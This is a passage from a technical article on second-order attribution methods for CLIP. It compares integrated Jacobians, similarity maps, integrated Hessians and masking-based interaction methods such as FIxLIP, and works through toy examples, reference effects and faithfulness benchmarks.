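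Using a single step can give a large error. In the toy model, patch 1 contributes 2² = 4 to the first coordinate, but one step gives 8, as gradient × input did for the same function earlier. With 50 steps at α = 1/50, 2/50, ..., 1, the average derivative is 2.04 and the contribution is 4.08. The errors of the two encoders multiply. If the text encoder also squared an input of 2, the correct entry would be 16, but one step would give 64 and 50 steps would give about 16.65.

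In the toy model, using one step doubles every entry, giving a total of 20, so the ranking of the pairs stays the same. In a real encoder, the error varies between patches. The one-step estimate is exact for a patch with a linear effect, too high for one with a squared effect, and zero for one whose effect has levelled off by the end of the path. This can change the ranking, which a heatmap depends on.

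#### Multiplying the final vectors directly

The Image-Text Similarity Map (ITSM) needs no derivatives. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) take the image encoder's final output at each patch position, apply the projection that CLIP normally applies to the class token, and divide the result by its length. The patch's value is the dot product of this vector with the text vector. Moeller and colleagues extend this to pairs by using the text encoder's output at every token.

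Like the attribution table, an ITSM table uses one vector per patch and one per token. ITSM's vectors are the network's final outputs at each position, whereas cᵢ and tⱼ describe how much each position changed the vectors that CLIP compares. With a vision transformer, CLIP's score doesn't use the final patch outputs, so integrated Jacobians computed there would give every patch a value of zero. ITSM entries also have no fixed relation to the score, so an entry of 0.05 doesn't mean a contribution of 0.05.

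Li and colleagues found that their maps tended to be backwards. In both convolutional encoders and vision transformers, background patches were more similar to the text than patches showing the object it named. Training new projections with max pooling, which keeps only each channel's largest value across the patches, helped. Switching to an image encoder with much better attention maps didn't. The team concluded that CLIP's averaging over positions moves information about the object into the background. They also proposed inverting the map, which requires no training.

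*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) starts from the same similarity map because the map requires no backpropagation. It reports the same reversal, along with scattered high values at irrelevant positions. These results are evidence about what CLIP stores at its patch positions. But a reversed ITSM map is not evidence that the background produced the score, because the score isn't computed from those final patch vectors.

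### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a second-order method for models with one input. An integrated-gradients value is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it again. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much feature j affects the importance of feature i:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

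This applies to two different features. The method is called integrated Hessians because the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) obtains the same values by composing two attribution operators. It also proves that the order of the operators doesn't matter and that the values for a feature's pairs sum to its first-order value.

Janizek's team use the exclusive-or function as an example. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients assign the same values when both features are on as when both are off, even though two effects cancel in the first case and nothing happens in the second. Integrated Hessians distinguish the two cases by assigning a negative interaction when both features are on. The mixed difference also distinguishes them, since it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when both are on.

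One could apply integrated Hessians to CLIP's score by treating the image and caption as a single long input. The table would then include the patch–patch and token–token pairs that integrated Jacobians leave out, but the word–region entries would be hard to interpret. For example, let the score be x × y, with x = 2, y = 3 and references of zero. The score is zero if either input is at its reference, so the whole 6 is a joint effect. Integrated Jacobians assign all of it to the pair, whereas integrated Hessians assign 1.5 to the pair (x, y), 1.5 to (y, x), and 1.5 to each input on its own.

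Integrated Hessians use a single path, a line along which both inputs move away from their references together. Integrated Jacobians give each input its own line, with its own α or β, so they cover every combination of a partial image with a partial caption. The totals also differ, because integrated Hessians sum to f(a, b) − f(r_a, r_b), which still includes any effect of the image or the caption alone.

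A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and interactions computed from them vanish. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. Integrated Jacobians don't need this replacement because the mixed derivative of a dot product is a product of two first derivatives, which are generally not zero in a ReLU network.

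### Second-order effects of neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) uses "second-order" in an unrelated sense. It studies single neurons in the image encoder. A neuron's first-order effect is what it adds directly to the output, and its second-order effect is what reaches the output through the attention heads of later layers. "Order" here refers to the number of stages in the path through the network, not the number of input features, and the calculation involves no caption.

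Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images and points in roughly one direction of the shared space. They can therefore describe a neuron by a small set of texts whose vectors add up to that direction. These texts often name unrelated things, such as ships and cars. An attribution table has entries only for patches and tokens, so it doesn't show which neurons contributed to the match.

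## When the pairs add up to the score: references, layers and integration steps

In the frisbee example, the attribution table sums to 0.21, but CLIP's score for the photograph and the caption is 0.30. The missing 0.09 comes from the references. Anyone who computes a table has to choose the references, the layer for the hooks and the number of points on each path. All three choices affect how close the sum comes to the score and what a single entry means.

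### What the references leave out

In that example, the photograph scored 0.30 with the caption and 0.08 with padding, while the black image scored 0.05 with the caption and 0.04 with padding. These numbers split the score into four parts:

0.30 = 0.21 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04

The table shows why the word–region pairs sum to only 0.21. The photograph adds 0.04 even when the text is only padding, the caption adds 0.01 even when the image is black, and the black image with padding scores 0.04. These three terms make up the other 30% of the score. More integration steps cannot recover it, because even the exact integral gives 0.21.

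The total can also have a different sign from the score. If a caption about soup scores 0.10 with the photograph and 0.07 with the black image, its table sums to 0.10 − 0.07 − 0.08 + 0.04 = −0.01, although the score is positive.

Comparisons between captions are less affected, because the terms for the shared photograph and padding cancel. The totals of the frisbee and soup tables differ by 0.22, and the scores differ by 0.20. The 0.02 gap is the difference between the black image's scores with the two captions. Tables can therefore explain a ranking of captions fairly well even if they leave out much of each score, as long as the black image scores about the same with every caption.

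Moeller and colleagues treat the table's sum as an approximation of the score, but neither they nor Shankar and colleagues report measured reference scores for any CLIP model.

CLIP's training gives no particular reason to expect the reference scores to be zero. Adding the same amount to every score in a batch leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of pᵢ by the same factor. Training therefore controls the differences between scores but not where zero lies. Checking the reference scores takes only one encoding of the black image and one of the padding caption. Printing the four scores next to a table would let readers see how much of the match the table covers.

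### Exact sums in retrained sentence encoders

Möller and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 with sentence encoders, for which they used a row of padding tokens as long as the sentence as the reference. A reference that the encoder maps to the zero vector would solve it, because its dot product with anything is zero. Such an input is hard to find, so they moved the zero point instead. They subtract the reference's vector from every sentence's vector:

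e(c) = e′(c) − e′(r)

Here e′ is the original encoder, c a sentence and r its reference. The reference's embedding is now the zero vector by construction. Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, which is zero for the reference, so they also replaced the cosine with a dot product.

The new score is therefore the mixed difference of the original encoder's dot products. The adjustment redefines the score so that the entries in the table add up to all of it. In the frisbee example, the adjusted model would output 0.21 instead of 0.30. The encoders needed fine-tuning because they had not been trained to produce useful scores of this kind.

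The team fine-tuned five models with and without the adjustment on the STS benchmark, which contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The figures below are rank correlations between model scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The prefix "S-" marks models that were already sentence encoders before this fine-tuning. The others had only been trained on language modelling.

| Model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
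|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest, because the best adjusted model is only 1.7 points behind its standard version when both use cosine. However, the attributions add up exactly to the adjusted model's dot product, which reaches 82.6, 5 points below the standard version's score. For RoBERTa, the same gap is more than 17 points.

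Another drawback of the adjustment is that the exact table explains only the retrained network, so a developer whose search engine runs on the original network still has no explanation of its scores.

### Approximate attributions

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó dropped the retraining in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024) but kept the formula for the table. Subtracting a fixed vector from an encoder's output doesn't change its derivatives, so with the same weights and the same similarity measure, the exact and approximate variants produce identical tables. Any difference between their tables must come from the retraining or from the switch between cosine and dot product.

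In later papers, Opitz and colleagues write that the approximate attributions "correlate sufficiently" with the exact ones, and Shankar and colleagues write that the two "agree very well" and conclude that the reference terms can be ignored in practice. Neither paper gives a figure, and each has one of the method's developers as a co-author.

Agreement between tables doesn't support that conclusion about the reference terms. Two tables can correlate perfectly even when every entry in one is twice the corresponding entry in the other, so a correlation doesn't show whether either one sums to the score.

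If both sentences use the same row of padding as their reference, an unmodified sentence encoder gives the two references the same vector. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1, so this term cannot be near zero. For example, if two sentences score 0.80 with each other and 0.30 each with the padding, their table sums to 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 1 = 1.20 instead of 0.80. The table may still rank the word pairs sensibly.

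CLIP doesn't have this problem, because the black image and the padding caption go through different encoders. For the same reason, results from sentence encoders can't replace a measurement on CLIP. Opitz and colleagues recommend the exact variant to users who need to know how trustworthy an explanation is, but the CLIP studies all use the approximate one.

### How many steps are enough

The number of integration steps needed depends heavily on the layer. In S-MPNet, Möller and colleagues measured the gap between the table's sum and the adjusted model's score. At layer 9, the gap averaged 0.005 with 50 steps. At layer 7, reducing it to 0.002 took 1,000 steps. At shallower layers, it had not started to converge at 2,500 steps, the most their implementation and hardware allowed.

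This is probably because hooking a shallow layer leaves more of the network between the path and the output, so the derivative can change more abruptly along the path. Suppose the output is flat except over 1/500 of the path, where it rises by 1 with a slope of 500. Fifty evenly spaced points will usually all miss the rise, and the estimate will be 0. If one point lands on it, the estimate will be 500/50 = 10. Neither is close to the true value of 1, and adding a few more points won't help much.

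Smooth functions are far easier to integrate, but the position of the points still matters. Moeller and colleagues use points that include the end of the path but not its start, so 50 points gave 4.08 instead of 4 for the squared input in the toy model. Points in the middle of each interval would have given exactly 4.

The number of integration steps needed doesn't depend on depth alone. RoBERTa has as many layers as S-MPNet, yet with 2,500 steps its errors had started to converge at every layer, and the error at the input was about 0.01. In the shallower S-distillRoBERTa, all layers converged with few steps. A step count that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

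Hooks for CLIP are usually placed at the second-last hidden layer. So little of the encoder remains after that layer that 50 integration steps may well be enough, but Moeller and colleagues do not report the integration error for CLIP.

In an unmodified model, this integration error has to be measured by comparing the table's total with the mixed difference instead of the score. If the frisbee table summed to 0.22, the error would be 0.01, because the mixed difference is 0.21. Comparing the total with the score would give a gap of 0.08, which combines 0.09 from the references with the 0.01 error in the opposite direction. Even if the total matched the mixed difference exactly, individual entries could be wrong, since one could be 0.03 too high and another 0.03 too low.

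Results from Shankar and colleagues suggest that such a check would be worthwhile. They compared CLIP's attributions to an object, such as a cake, after a verb that singles it out ("eat") and after one that doesn't ("move"). With raw attributions, the estimated effect of the verb ranged from −4.42 to 0.23 across four models, and none was statistically significant. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so effects as large as −4.42 need an explanation. Large positive and negative entries may have cancelled, the software may have used the vectors before the division by length, or the integration may not have converged. The paper doesn't report the sums, which would help distinguish these explanations.

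The same team excluded a fifth model, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN data, because it gave the target object negative values as soon as the verb appeared. They suspect an artifact of the model or of their processing. Moeller and colleagues had analysed a model of this type without reporting such a problem, so it makes sense to check the processing first.

### What a position in a deep layer stands for

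Explaining deep layers takes little compute, but their positions no longer correspond neatly to patches and words. The vector at the disc's position in the second-to-last layer could have picked up information about the dog at many earlier layers.

A small linear example shows how much the choice of layer can matter. The dog patch and the disc patch each have the value 1, with references of 0. The first layer leaves the dog's position unchanged and adds half of the dog's value to the disc's position, so the hidden values are 1 and 1.5. The output is their sum, 2.5. With hooks at the hidden layer, the dog's position contributes 1 and the disc's position 1.5. With hooks at the input, the dog contributes 1.5 and the disc 1. Both attributions are complete and have no integration error, but they rank the patches in opposite orders.

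Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that a position in an intermediate layer is not strictly tied to the input feature at that position. Opitz and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that compare final token vectors directly, and think attributing to earlier layers can reduce the problem. Attributing to the second-to-last layer gains little of that benefit.

For sentence encoders, Möller and colleagues argue that intermediate positions still correspond to their tokens in context, partly because language-model pre-training involves predicting words at particular positions, which trains the network to keep information about each word in its place. This argument doesn't carry over to CLIP, whose contrastive training includes no such task for words or patches. Some local information should still survive in CLIP, because transformer layers add to a position's vector instead of replacing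 it.

In vision transformers, the class token's contribution depends on the layer. At the input, its vector is the same for the photograph and the black image, so its contribution is zero. By the second-last layer, it contains information from the patches and differs between the two images, so its contribution needs its own row. The H × W × S table that Moeller and colleagues describe has no such row, so its entries need not sum to the mixed difference even with exact integrals.

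The end token causes a similar difficulty on the text side. In a deep layer, its position already holds a summary of the caption, so a large value in its column can't be attributed to any one word.

The path also depends on the layer. A straight line in pixel values from a black image to a photograph passes through darker copies of that photograph. At a hidden layer, the line connects two internal states, and possibly no picture would produce the states in between. The mathematics still holds, but some of the derivatives are then taken at states that never occur when the network is in use.

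### What the tables look like in sentence encoders

Möller and colleagues computed tables for 1,000 sentence pairs from the STS test set and found that the signs of the values depend on the layer. In S-MPNet, 38% of the values were negative at layer 11, while 95% were positive at the output. In one example, the word "poorly", which reverses the meaning of a sentence, lowers the score in the tables for layers 7 and 11 but not in the output table. Almost all output values were also positive in RoBERTa and S-distillRoBERTa, as were those in RoBERTa's last encoder layers.

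A plausible explanation is that each output vector contains so much information from its sentence that all the vectors resemble one another. Whatever the cause, a count of negative values describes only one layer of a model. The same caution applies to negative values between mismatched objects in CLIP.

Shankar and colleagues consider negative values unreliable, so they set these to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This gave the most consistent results of the four treatments they tried. The resulting values show how the positive attribution is distributed over the image, but they no longer sum to the score.

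The few strongest pairs are a poor guide to how the model arrived at its score, though they are easier to take in than a full table. In S-MPNet, the 5% of pairs with the largest absolute values summed to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. A partial sum can exceed the score or even be negative, because the remaining pairs may cancel much of it. Some of the spread may also come from dissimilar sentences, whose near-zero scores make any percentage large. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the deviation below 5%, and at least 92% to bring it below 2%.

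Pairs of nouns and verbs were especially common among the highest values. The team averaged over a word's tokens to get a value for the whole word, which changes the total. If a word consists of two tokens with values of 0.03 and 0.02, it contributes 0.05 to the score, but its average is 0.025. Words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces will therefore look less important than they are.

A single table can also make an encoder look better than it is. Opitz and colleagues cite three studies, including the 2024 attribution paper, as evidence that text similarity models don't take sufficient account of negation, although the example in which "not" and "good" match "bad" suggests that the encoder handles it well. Tables can also differ between models, as Möller and colleagues show with sentence pairs for which two encoders agree well on the score but distribute it differently over the words.

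## Measuring word–region interactions by masking

Computing integrated Jacobians requires the derivatives of both encoders, and the positions in a deep layer no longer correspond to single patches and words. Masking methods avoid both problems by hiding patches and words in the input itself and recording how the score changes.

For one region and one word, four scores are enough. Take the frisbee photograph with its caption, and hide the disc, the word "frisbee", both or neither:

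| | "frisbee" visible | "frisbee" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Disc visible | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Disc hidden | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Showing the disc raises the score by 0.06 when the caption includes "frisbee" and by 0.02 when it doesn't. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 0.04. This is the same mixed difference as before, computed for one region and one word instead of the whole image and caption.

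The value of 0.04 applies only when the dog, the lawn and the other words are visible. If the lawn were hidden too, the disc might be the only sign of a game, and its interaction with "frisbee" could be larger. A ViT-B/16 image with a 30-token caption has 226 features, so each pair has 224 others around it and 2²²⁴ possible contexts. That is too many to compute, so a masking method needs a rule for weighting the contexts and a way to estimate the interaction from a small sample of them.

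### Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

The usual rules come from game theory, where a group of players earns a payoff together. Here the players are the patches and tokens, a group is whatever is visible, and the payoff v is the score. For patch i, token j and a context S of other visible features, the interaction is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages Δ so that every size of context has the same total weight. With 224 other features, the single context with none of them visible therefore counts as much as all the contexts with 112 visible put together. The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every context the same weight. Most contexts have about half of the features visible, so about 95% of the weight goes to contexts with between 97 and 127 visible.

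*Model-Agnostic Explainability for Visual Search* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) extends Shapley explanations to the similarity of two images. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the interaction of every patch–token pair by averaging Δ over random contexts. It also applies this method to models in which words and patches attend to one another, which integrated Jacobians cannot handle. On a laptop, one input took 17.5 seconds with 32 contexts and 70 seconds with 128.

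The index being estimated depends on how contexts are sampled. Wang and Wang define their values by the Shapley formula, but their printed algorithm draws contexts uniformly at random, which would estimate the Banzhaf index. They also mention sampling separately by context size, which could restore the Shapley weights.

Each table is summarised by the share of its total absolute interaction that is positive. CLIP's share was 0.57 for one COCO photograph with its true caption and 0.47 for another with a similar but wrong caption. Random errors around zero would also give about 0.5, so a share this close to a half is hard to interpret unless the sampling error is known.

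### InteractionLIME

Instead of averaging Δ separately for each pair, one can fit a simple model to the scores of many masked inputs and read all the interactions from its coefficients. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this for models with one input, usually with a linear model. Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, adapted it to two inputs as InteractionLIME. Their substitute model is

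φ(zᵃ, zᵇ) = zᵃᵀWzᵇ + c

The vector zᵃ has a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one, and zᵇ does the same for the tokens. The first term expands to the sum of the weights Wᵢⱼ over each pair of a visible patch and a visible token. W therefore has the same shape as an attribution table.

Moeller and colleagues found no public code and reimplemented the method. They draw 1,000 masked versions of the image and caption, hiding each patch and token with probability 0.3. They replace hidden patches with the image's mean and hidden tokens with a padding token. They then choose W and c to minimise the squared error between φ and CLIP's scores, weighting each version by the average of two cosine similarities, one between the masked and original images and one between the masked and original captions. Versions closer to the original therefore count more.

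The result depended heavily on the settings of the fit, and Moeller's team had to tune them extensively to make the fit converge stably. Rescaling zᵃ and zᵇ by the square roots of the numbers of patches and tokens helped.

A likely reason is that the fit has more unknowns than scores. A ViT-B/16 image and a ten-token caption have 1,960 pairs, which gives 1,961 unknowns but only 1,000 scores. Many tables can match those scores equally well, and the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point determine which one the fit produces. Moeller and colleagues likewise suspect that 1,000 samples are enough for about ten tokens but not for about 200 patches, because the method did much better on captions than on images.

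The substitute model also has no terms for single features, a weakness that more samples would not fix. In the four-mask example, it has to predict the same score, c, for all three versions with something hidden. If all four versions count equally, the best fit is c = 0.24, the average of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.23. W for the pair is then 0.06, although the interaction is 0.04. The extra 0.02 comes from effects that the disc and the word have on their own.

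### FIxLIP

Baniecki and colleagues include those single effects in FIxLIP (faithful interaction explanations of language–image pre-training models). They predict the score for a set M of visible features as

ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the features in M and the second over all pairs in M, including pairs of patches and pairs of tokens. The constant e₀ is the predicted score with everything hidden. In the four-mask example, if we treat the rest of the input as fixed, e₀ is 0.23 and the other terms are 0.02 for the disc, 0.01 for "frisbee" and 0.04 for the pair. These add up to 0.30.

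Baniecki's team hid a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the model's usual normalisation. Normalisation subtracts an average colour, so a hidden patch looks like a flat square of that colour, not a black one. They hid a token by blocking attention to it, and left the start, end and padding tokens unmasked. They checked that the score with everything hidden stays about the same for captions of different lengths. Their code computes interactions from the score after CLIP multiplies it by a learned constant of about 100, so an interaction of 0.04 before scaling appears as 4.

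#### What p controls

With 226 features, pairs alone cannot reproduce the score of every masked input. FIxLIP chooses the values that minimise a weighted squared error, which Baniecki and colleagues call p-faithfulness:

F_p = Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) (ν(M) − ν̂(M))²

Here n is the number of features, |M| the number of visible ones and ν(M) the model's actual score. The weight of M is the probability of drawing it if each feature is visible with probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.5, all masks have the same weight. At p = 0.7, a typical mask shows about 34 of the 49 patches of a ViT-B/32 image, and at p = 0.3 it shows about 15.

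The resulting pair values are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which average Δ over contexts where each of the other features is visible with probability p. Marichal and Mathonet define these interactions through this kind of least-squares fit in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010). They also interpret the Shapley interaction index as a centre of mass of the weighted Banzhaf indexes, which in effect means that it averages them over all values of p, including those near zero, where almost nothing is visible.

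Baniecki's team prefer the Banzhaf version for CLIP mainly because hiding most patches makes the image unrecognisable and the remaining words ambiguous, so the score may reflect how CLIP reacts to strange inputs. A higher p keeps the fit closer to ordinary photographs and captions. In their tests, values fitted at p = 0.7 predicted the scores of p = 0.3 masks much better than values fitted at p = 0.3 predicted the scores of p = 0.7 masks.

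The toy model used earlier for integrated Jacobians shows what p does to the values. Its score of 10 has two parts. Patch 1 and token 1 together produce 4, and the other 6 appears only if patch 1, patch 2 and token 2 are all visible. The best fits are:

| Term | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 with token 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch 1 with token 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Patch 2 with token 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
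| Patch 1 with patch 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Patch 1, patch 2 and token 2 alone | −1.5 each | −2.94 each |
| Constant | 0.75 | 2.06 |
| Sum | 9.25 | 9.84 |

The two-way effect is 4 at either setting. The three-way effect has no term of its own, so the fit spreads it over three pairs, whose values depend on p. The single values are negative even though no feature lowers the score. They correct for the pair terms, which would otherwise make the predicted score too high when only two of the three features are visible.

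The sums also do not equal the score of 10. FIxLIP minimises an average error over masks, so its values need not add up to the score of the complete input. Integrated Jacobians also fail completeness, but there the references cause the gap.

Baniecki and colleagues suspect a three-way effect in a photograph of a clock with lettering on it. A patch containing the letter T and part of an O interacts strongly with another patch of the same word and with the caption token "town". FIxLIP can represent a three-way effect only as separate pairs.

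#### Back to single values

The explanation converts to an ordinary heatmap. Feature i gets

eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

This is its own effect plus p times each of its interactions, because each partner is visible with probability p. In the four-mask example, the disc gets 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04 at p = 0.5, which is the average of its effect with the word (0.06) and without it (0.02). At p = 0.7 it gets 0.048.

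Interpreting eᵢ without the pairs is risky. In a photograph of an elephant and a small bird, "bird" has a negative value of its own but interacts positively with the one patch that shows the bird. Removing the word could raise or lower the score, depending on what else is visible.

### From m masks to m² scores

An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 link a patch with a token, 19,110 link two patches, and 435 link two tokens. Estimating a value for every pair requires a great many scores, which the separate encoders make easier to compute.

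Since p applies to each feature independently, one can draw image masks and text masks separately. CLIP's image vector doesn't depend on the caption, so after encoding m masked images and m masked captions, one can score every masked image against every masked caption with a dot product. This produces m² scores from 2m encoder runs. A model that mixes words and patches inside the network would need a separate run for each score.

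Baniecki's team use 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) scores and draw more masks for the input with more features. By their rule, a ViT-B/32 image with a ten-token caption gets about 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions. Pairing every masked image with every masked caption gives all 2.1 million scores from only about 7,400 encodings. Someone who could query the model only for scores, and not for vectors, would need a separate query for each pair.

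Thousands of the scores share a masked caption, so together they are less informative than 2.1 million independent scores would be. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of F_p is still unbiased, and they bound its variance. With m image masks and m text masks, the variance is at best that of an estimate from m² independent scores and at worst about that of an estimate from m/2. Within these limits, the variance for a particular image and caption depends on how much of the error varies with the image mask alone or the text mask alone.

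For SigLIP 2, the shared encodings made model inference more than 20 times faster, but the whole computation only about 5 times faster, because drawing the masks and solving the least-squares problem also take time. It is not known whether the Shapley weights can be split into independent image and text parts, so the Shapley version of FIxLIP has to draw whole masks. In roughly the same time, it gets 2¹⁷ scores, a sixteenth as many.

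For larger images, Baniecki's team reduce the number of pairs by either fitting only the 5,880 patch–token pairs or first computing single values and keeping the 72 features with the largest absolute values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. The second option can discard strong interactions, which a second-order method is meant to find. If the disc interacts positively with "frisbee" and equally negatively with "dog", its single value may be near zero, and it may be dropped.

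### How the values differ from integrated Jacobians

In the toy model at p = 0.5, FIxLIP gives patch–token values of 4, 3, 0 and 3, the same as integrated Jacobians. It also gives the pair of patches a value of 3, which shows a joint effect that the integrated-Jacobian table does not. FIxLIP scores pairs of words too. In the elephant photograph, "elephant" interacts positively with "small" as well as with the patches that show the animal.

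The two tables agree in this example, but they need not agree in general. Masking uses only inputs in which each patch is fully present or fully absent, whereas a path fades all the patches in together and adds up derivatives along the way. Suppose the image encoder's second coordinate were x₁²x₂ instead of x₁x₂. It would still need both patches, so masking would give them equal credit. The straight path would give patch 1 two thirds of the credit, because x₁ is squared.

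FIxLIP also keeps the effects of the image or caption alone, which integrated Jacobians leave out. It assigns them to the constant, the single-feature values and the pairs within the image or within the caption. If no effect involved more than two features and both methods used the same references, each method's patch–token values would sum to the mixed difference. CLIP does have effects involving more than two features, because attention combines many patches at once and dividing by the vector's length makes each patch's effect depend on all the others.

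The two methods also define features at different stages. FIxLIP masks patches of the input image, so a patch's value includes the effect of information that spreads from it to other positions in the network. Integrated Jacobians at the second-last layer attribute that effect to the positions where the information ends up, so the two methods can assign different values to the same patch without either being wrong.

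However, FIxLIP's values depend on how CLIP encodes masked inputs. A photograph with 15 flat squares in it is unlike most of CLIP's training data, and so is a caption without its noun. Masking with black squares, the image's mean colour or blurred patches could each give different interactions. For captions, Baniecki and colleagues list deleting the word or replacing it with an unknown-word token as alternatives to blocking attention. Wang and Wang use a mask token, which suits language models trained with such tokens, but CLIP's text encoder was not trained with them. A path at a hidden layer also passes through unnatural states, but with masking, users can at least look at the masked photographs and judge how strange they are.

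### "Doll" and "dollar"

In one photograph that Baniecki and colleagues discuss, the strongest interaction links the caption token "doll" with a patch where the word "dollar" is visible. They say the model could be called "right for the wrong reasons". The caption fits the picture, but much of the match for "doll" seems to come from lettering that begins with the same four letters.

An image heatmap could highlight the same patch, but few people would guess that the patch matched "doll". This is only one word–region pair in one photograph, so it doesn't show how often CLIP makes such matches. The match is easy to check by comparing four scores: one for the original image and caption, one with the lettering painted over, one with "doll" removed from the caption, and one with both changes.

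## Do the attributions describe what the model does?

The match between "doll" and "dollar" shows how an explanation can be right about a model and still look wrong to a person. If CLIP uses the lettering to match "doll", a faithful table has a high value for the word and the lettering. But a person drawing a box for "doll" would leave the lettering out, so a comparison with human boxes would count that value as an error. Agreement with boxes depends on both the explanation and the model, whereas faithfulness concerns only whether the explanation describes the model.

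Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a list of the word-region pairs that CLIP uses. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we had such a list, we wouldn't need to estimate importance. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the score changes as expected from the attributions.

### Deleting and inserting one input at a time

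In the deletion test, Moeller and colleagues keep the caption fixed and remove image patches one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and record the score after each removal. If the attributions are faithful, the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. In the insertion test, they start with every patch hidden and reveal them in the same order, so a large area is better. They also run both tests on the caption's tokens with the image fixed.

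These are the areas for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO:

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| One-step table (Interaction-CAM) | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
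| ITSM, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| ITSM, final outputs | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On images, integrated Jacobians give a deletion area 20% lower than a random order does. The one-step table, InteractionLIME and hidden-layer ITSM all stay within 3% of random, so their patch rankings are almost useless here.

InteractionLIME does much better on captions, which have far fewer features to estimate than images. It nearly ties with integrated Jacobians on OpenAI's model and beats them on a LAION model that Moeller's team fine-tuned on COCO. On the LAION model, its text deletion area is 4.05 against 4.32 for integrated Jacobians, and its text insertion area is 9.89 against 9.26.

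ITSM on the final outputs does worse than random on images, which fits the reversed maps that Li and colleagues found. The table can also be used to estimate how well an inverted map would do, because inserting patches from the highest value to the lowest produces the same partial images as deleting them from the lowest to the highest. The inverted map should therefore have a deletion area of 16.24 and an insertion area of 23.97, about the same as integrated Jacobians. This assumes that both tests blank out patches in the same way, which is supported by random order having equal areas in the two tests. On the fine-tuned LAION model, integrated Jacobians would have a clearer lead, with a deletion area of 65.94 against 69.01 for the inverted map and an insertion area of 113.35 against 101.35. Moeller and colleagues didn't include the inverted map among their baselines, so they may have left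 out the strongest one for images.

These tests also don't check whether the attributions pair each word with the right patches. Ranking patches for an unchanged caption takes one number per patch, and the natural choice is the patch's total over all words. The correct, swapped and undifferentiated tables for the dog and the ball have the same totals, so they would all produce the same order of deletion. An ordinary heatmap could be tested this way too, but the comparison doesn't include heatmaps from Grad-ECLIP.

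### Hiding patches and words together

Baniecki and colleagues hide parts of the image and the caption at the same time. For every possible number of visible patches and tokens, they use the explanation to choose the set that should give the highest score and the set that should give the lowest. They run CLIP on both sets and add up the differences between the two scores. A random explanation gets a total of about zero.

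The best set of ten features in a heatmap is the ten with the highest values. When attributions are assigned to pairs, a word may be worth including only together with its region, so the best set of twenty features need not contain the best set of ten. There are too many possible sets to check every one, so Baniecki's team use a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time.

One example photograph shows a smiling man and child. When most of the input is deleted, the set that FIxLIP selects for a low score keeps the words "man", "child" and "smiling" but leaves out the two faces. CLIP scores this combination lower than a completely masked input. The set selected by a first-order method still includes the word "restaurant", and its score stays close to that of the masked input.

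The test used 1,000 COCO pairs chosen for their especially high CLIP scores, so the results apply to captions that fit their images well. On ViT-B/32, FIxLIP did better than Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians. Its p = 0.7 version was more accurate until half of the input was missing, after which its p = 0.3 version was more accurate. FIxLIP's faithfulness dropped on ViT-B/16, which has four times as many patches. That comparison omits integrated Jacobians because their code ran out of memory on captions longer than 24 tokens.

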